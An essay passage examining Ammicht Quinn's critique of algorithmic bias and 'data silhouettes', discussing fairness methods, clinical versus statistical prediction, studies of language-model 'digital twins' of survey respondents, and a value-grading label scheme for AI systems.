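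Eubanks's work better illustrates a different problem, in which the data contain too much about the people at risk. In *Automating Inequality*, she examined a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of suspected child neglect or abuse. The program relies on public records, and poor families leave more of them. A mother's addiction treatment may appear in the county's data if she goes to a public clinic, but not if she pays for a private one. Ammicht Quinn describes poor parents as "oversampled" and quotes Eubanks's warning that such models can confuse "parenting while poor with poor parenting".

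Better-off families are missing from these data, whereas representation gaps usually involve disadvantaged people. More records from welfare offices would only make poor families look riskier. Recording wealthy parents' private therapy as well would make the data more balanced, but it would put everyone under surveillance. Using fewer of the existing records might be fairer, although the program could then overlook some children in danger. Eubanks's warning doesn't settle whether caseworkers would do better without the program, since they know many of the same families through the same offices.

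### What technical fairness methods can detect

Computer scientists have developed methods to measure and reduce differences in how a system treats groups. In the melanoma example, a developer could use such a method to compare the 10% of cases missed in group A with the 40% missed in group B, then lower the score at which the system flags a mole in group B. This would find more cancers but also send more healthy people for a biopsy.

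Ammicht Quinn considers these methods important, but she objects that most of them use definitions of bias that are easy to compute, such as uneven error rates for a single variable, and so have difficulty detecting structural or indirect discrimination.

The restriction to a single variable is the easier part to fix. Gebru describes a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired both women and Black people. But it hired women as secretaries, a job it didn't give to Black people, and Black people as factory workers, a job it didn't give to women. Separate checks by race and sex would miss this, but checking the combinations, as *Gender Shades* did, would find it. Each combination contains fewer people, though, so the estimates become less certain.

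Structural discrimination is harder to correct, because fairness methods usually treat recorded outcomes as accurate. Suppose officials investigate poor families more readily and therefore record more neglect among them. A program that predicts those records equally well for rich and poor families would pass a test of equal accuracy and still reproduce the officials' bias. Ammicht Quinn is right about this problem, and better calculations on the same records won't fix it.

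Andrus and Villeneuve share many of Ammicht Quinn's doubts, but they also give the best argument for measuring how systems treat different groups. Nearly all fairness methods require data on who belongs to which group, and companies often lack it. Discrimination then comes to light when individuals report shocking cases and companies hurriedly redesign their systems, while subtler forms stay hidden. Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables can stand in for it, and systems built this way have often been as discriminatory as those they replaced. It is very hard to show that a system is unjust without comparing error rates across groups, even though the comparison can't prove that a system is just.

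Collecting the sensitive data raises the paradox of exposure again. Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways to do it. Asking people directly gives the most accurate answers, but many decline. Paid staff can fill in missing data by labelling people from photographs or text, but their guesses are less reliable. Software can guess at lower cost, but with greater risk to accuracy and privacy. They therefore consider methods that protect privacy and arrangements that give people a say in how an organisation uses their data.

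Official statisticians have an advantage here because German law already separates their data from decisions about individuals. They can compare a company's data with the population and tell the company which groups are under-represented, but the company has to measure for itself how often its system fails those groups.

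## Data silhouettes: the limits of knowing people through numbers

The second problem in Ammicht Quinn's abstract, the "data silhouette", would remain even if a dataset left nobody out. The abstract doesn't explain the image, but a silhouette can trace a profile exactly and still leave the face blank. Better data can sometimes fix gaps in representation. But a data silhouette is a mistake about what data can tell us, so it can arise even from a complete and accurate record, and more data may only make the mistake more tempting.

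The 2019 essay, *Die Vermessenheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, has the clearest example, though it doesn't use the term "data silhouettes". Ammicht Quinn writes that people are not their blood pressure, however important it may be. A patient also has wishes and hopes, perhaps a faith, an idea of a good life, and people she loves or can't stand. Ammicht Quinn argues that none of this can be expressed in numbers, although it often determines how people live and what health means to them.

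The idea resembles the "data double", a term from the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson. In 2000 they described how surveillance systems separate people into streams of data and reassemble the streams elsewhere as virtual copies. Institutions build and act on a data double, whereas a silhouette requires an observer who takes the outline for the person. "Data double" therefore better fits a bank clerk who refuses a loan because of a credit file, even though he knows the file isn't a human being. A doctor who sees good results on a screen and doesn't ask the patient how she is would be an example of the "data silhouette".

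### Measuring, mismeasuring and presuming

In both the essay and her 2021 slides, Ammicht Quinn borrows the sociologist Steffen Mau's observation that the German word *vermessen* can mean to measure, to measure wrongly, or to be presumptuous. Mau also explained this in a 2017 interview with the weekly der Freitag. For example, a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure, but measures it wrongly if the cuff is too small. It is presumptuous for a doctor to conclude from a correct reading that the patient is doing well.

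Ammicht Quinn wants continual checks and corrections where AI systems mismeasure people because of familiar prejudices. But correcting the data would not fix presumption, the belief that everything is measurable. Representation gaps are mostly a problem of mismeasurement, while silhouettes are mostly a problem of presumption.

On her slides she adds that data are never raw, quoting the media historian Lisa Gitelman, who calls the belief in raw data a "seemingly indispensable misperception". Someone always decides what to record and which categories to use. Mau told der Freitag that all data absorb norms, political ideas and interests, though this often stays hidden. One of his examples was gross domestic product, which counts a paid carer's work but not a daughter's unpaid care. The figure isn't false, but people who treat it as a raw fact are unlikely to ask what it leaves out.

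Ammicht Quinn's call for continual scrutiny of quantification seems to rest on the premises that some of what matters in a life can't be expressed in numbers, and that anyone who relies on numbers alone to make a decision ignores it.

Health economists attach numbers to wishes when they ask patients how many years of life they would give up to be free of an illness, so the claim about what numbers can't express is too strong if it means that nobody can do this. It is more plausible if it means that numbers leave something out, since the answer "two years" omits the patient's reasons. But a doctor's impression omits things too, especially after a ten-minute appointment. Ammicht Quinn concedes that an AI system may sometimes apply numerical knowledge better than a person. She also lists experiential, intuitive, tactile and emotional knowledge, but she doesn't show that doctors use these kinds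 reliably.

### Statistical prediction and expert judgement

Psychologists have found that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. This is a problem for the essay, because if the things that numbers omit matter to a decision, an expert who meets the person should do better than a formula. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies and found that formulas nearly always matched or beat clinicians. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially better in at most 16% of the studies. They did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, where a good listener should have the advantage.

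One likely reason is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while a clinician may be swayed by a vivid detail. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can overrule it. But a broken leg is easy to record, so the formula is missing a fact, not facing one that numbers can't express.

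A model can predict its target accurately even if the target is a poor measure of what matters. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's future treatment, which was used as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

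This is strong evidence against trusting a score merely because it predicts something well. It is weaker evidence that what can't be quantified matters, because the remedy was a better number. The software had, in Mau's terms, mismeasured need, and when Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer to predict health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

Ammicht Quinn's view is more convincing when a decision depends on what somebody wants. Suppose a drug would lower a patient's risk of a stroke but make her too dizzy to work in her garden. A formula may estimate both probabilities better than her doctor can, but the probabilities don't determine which outcome she should mind more. The comparisons by Meehl and Grove can't determine this either, because they require an outcome to check a prediction against. So numbers alone may be enough for many forecasts, but for a choice like this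 somebody also has to ask the patient.

### Simulating people from their own words

Language models can process a patient's wishes and life story as text. In a literal sense, this refutes the claim that such things don't translate into numbers, since a model first converts every word into numbers. It is less clear how much about the person those numbers preserve. Researchers have tested this by building "digital twins", simulations meant to answer questions as a particular real person would.

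Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The current version of the paper uses the model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. It was right 72.8% of the time when given both the interview and the survey answers, compared with 60.4% when given only demographic facts. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

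These simulations did reflect individuals, since they agreed with the person more often than with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. But Park and colleagues also found that removing much of the interview reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Accuracy was 69.4% with the interview alone, 67.1% when they deleted four-fifths of the transcript, and 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking.

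The interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict how people would behave in five economic games with real money. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's accounts of themselves may not reveal how they act when generosity costs them money.

Peng, Gui and colleagues were less impressed in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the people with their digital twins in 19 new studies. They counted near misses as partly right, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale is 83% accurate. The correlation measures whether the twins rank people in the right order on a question, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

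| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

A company could truthfully advertise digital twins that are 75% accurate, although a model that knows nothing about the customer scores almost as well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated personality tests, where average error was often low because the simulated answers matched how people usually score.

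Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtracted the average human answer to each question and tested how well models predicted what remained. Across four datasets, predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the remaining variation. In all four, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the model. More than half of the variation persisted when the same people answered again about four weeks later, so it wasn't just noise. Most of this stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes coriander less, and the models recovered about a tenth of it.

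Two of the datasets came from the same participant pool that Peng and colleagues used, so the two papers aren't fully independent. The papers don't necessarily contradict Park's results. Park's interviews touched on politics, religion and family, which the General Social Survey also asks about, while Peng's twins faced unfamiliar experiments. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that models recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences on support for policies, but less than 1% on other subjects. A simulation seems to work best when the question is close to something the person has already talked about.

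That may also explain why Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) found a better correlation in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built digital twins of 500 people from a German household survey and tested them on 183 withheld questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. They call every digital twin a "lossy representation" and aim only for one close enough to be useful in market research. They also suggest that companies could build twins from customer records they already hold. A company might then use a customer's data silhouette to predict her answers to questions it never asked her.

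None of these results shows that numbers can't capture the missing part of a person. Almost all the tests required answers on a scale or from a list, so the researchers had quantified people's attitudes before any model tried to predict them. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the stable differences that Ahn's models mostly missed. Because the tests relied on such answers, a perfect score wouldn't refute Ammicht Quinn either. It would show that a model can predict which box someone ticks. But a patient deciding about treatment may need to change her mind or explain why none of the boxes fits, and better twins would make it easier to forget to ask her.

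### Rating AI systems by their values

Ammicht Quinn's slides contain a hard case for her warning. A 2024 slide headed "Operationalizing Values" links to a scheme that turns ethical values into grades, which the AI Ethics Impact Group set out in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. Ammicht Quinn was not one of the 17 authors, but three of them worked at the Tübingen ethics centre: Jessica Heesen, Wulf Loh and Thilo Hagendorff, who had criticised ethics guidelines the year before. The link suggests she thought the scheme worth knowing about, but she does not assess it on the slide.

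The scheme's four levels are values, criteria, indicators and observables. For the value of transparency, one criterion is whether developers disclose where their data come from. An indicator for this criterion is whether they have documented the origin, and the observables are the possible answers, from comprehensive logging to none. The answers determine a grade, for instance from A to G, for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

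The AI Ethics Impact Group advises against averaging the answers. A pupil can offset a D in one mathematics test with a B in another, but a system that fails to address known biases shouldn't get a good grade for justice just because its paperwork is excellent. Each grade therefore has minimum requirements. The drawback is that a developer gains little by exceeding them on any single indicator.

The grades describe a system regardless of its use, so the second step is to assess the use by how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. The same recommendation software might select clothing advertisements or control access to medicines. The five resulting classes range from uses that raise no ethical requirements to uses for which no automated system is acceptable.

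The scheme fits Ammicht Quinn's warning in several ways. It grades systems rather than people, keeps the six values separate, and leaves regulators and users to decide what is acceptable. The group also states that nobody can deduce the indicators from the values, so people have to argue about the choice of indicators at every level. This is close to the point that data are never raw. Ammicht Quinn herself calls the importance of measurement beyond question, and asks how we should measure the value of measuring.

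The label is more troubling than the method behind it. It is meant to inform consumers at a glance, and someone who sees an A for justice won't see the arguments about what justice should include. One indicator is whether affected groups can take part, and the best answer is "Yes, on a regular basis". A company could meet them every month, ignore everything they said and still give that answer. The grade would then be a silhouette of the company's conduct, correctly showing that the meetings took place but not whether anybody listened.

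The choice of values can also change without a consumer noticing. Hallensleben (2023), in *Operationalising Trust*, dates a later "AI Trust Standard & Label" to April 2022. A specification based on the scheme, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, lists only five values. It omits environmental sustainability and replaces "justice" with "fairness". The original group had preferred "justice" as the broader term because it covered the poorly paid work of labelling data. Ammicht Quinn had raised concerns about both the environment and this work in her 2019 essay. Under the later list, a system could presumably earn the top rating for every value however much electricity it used.
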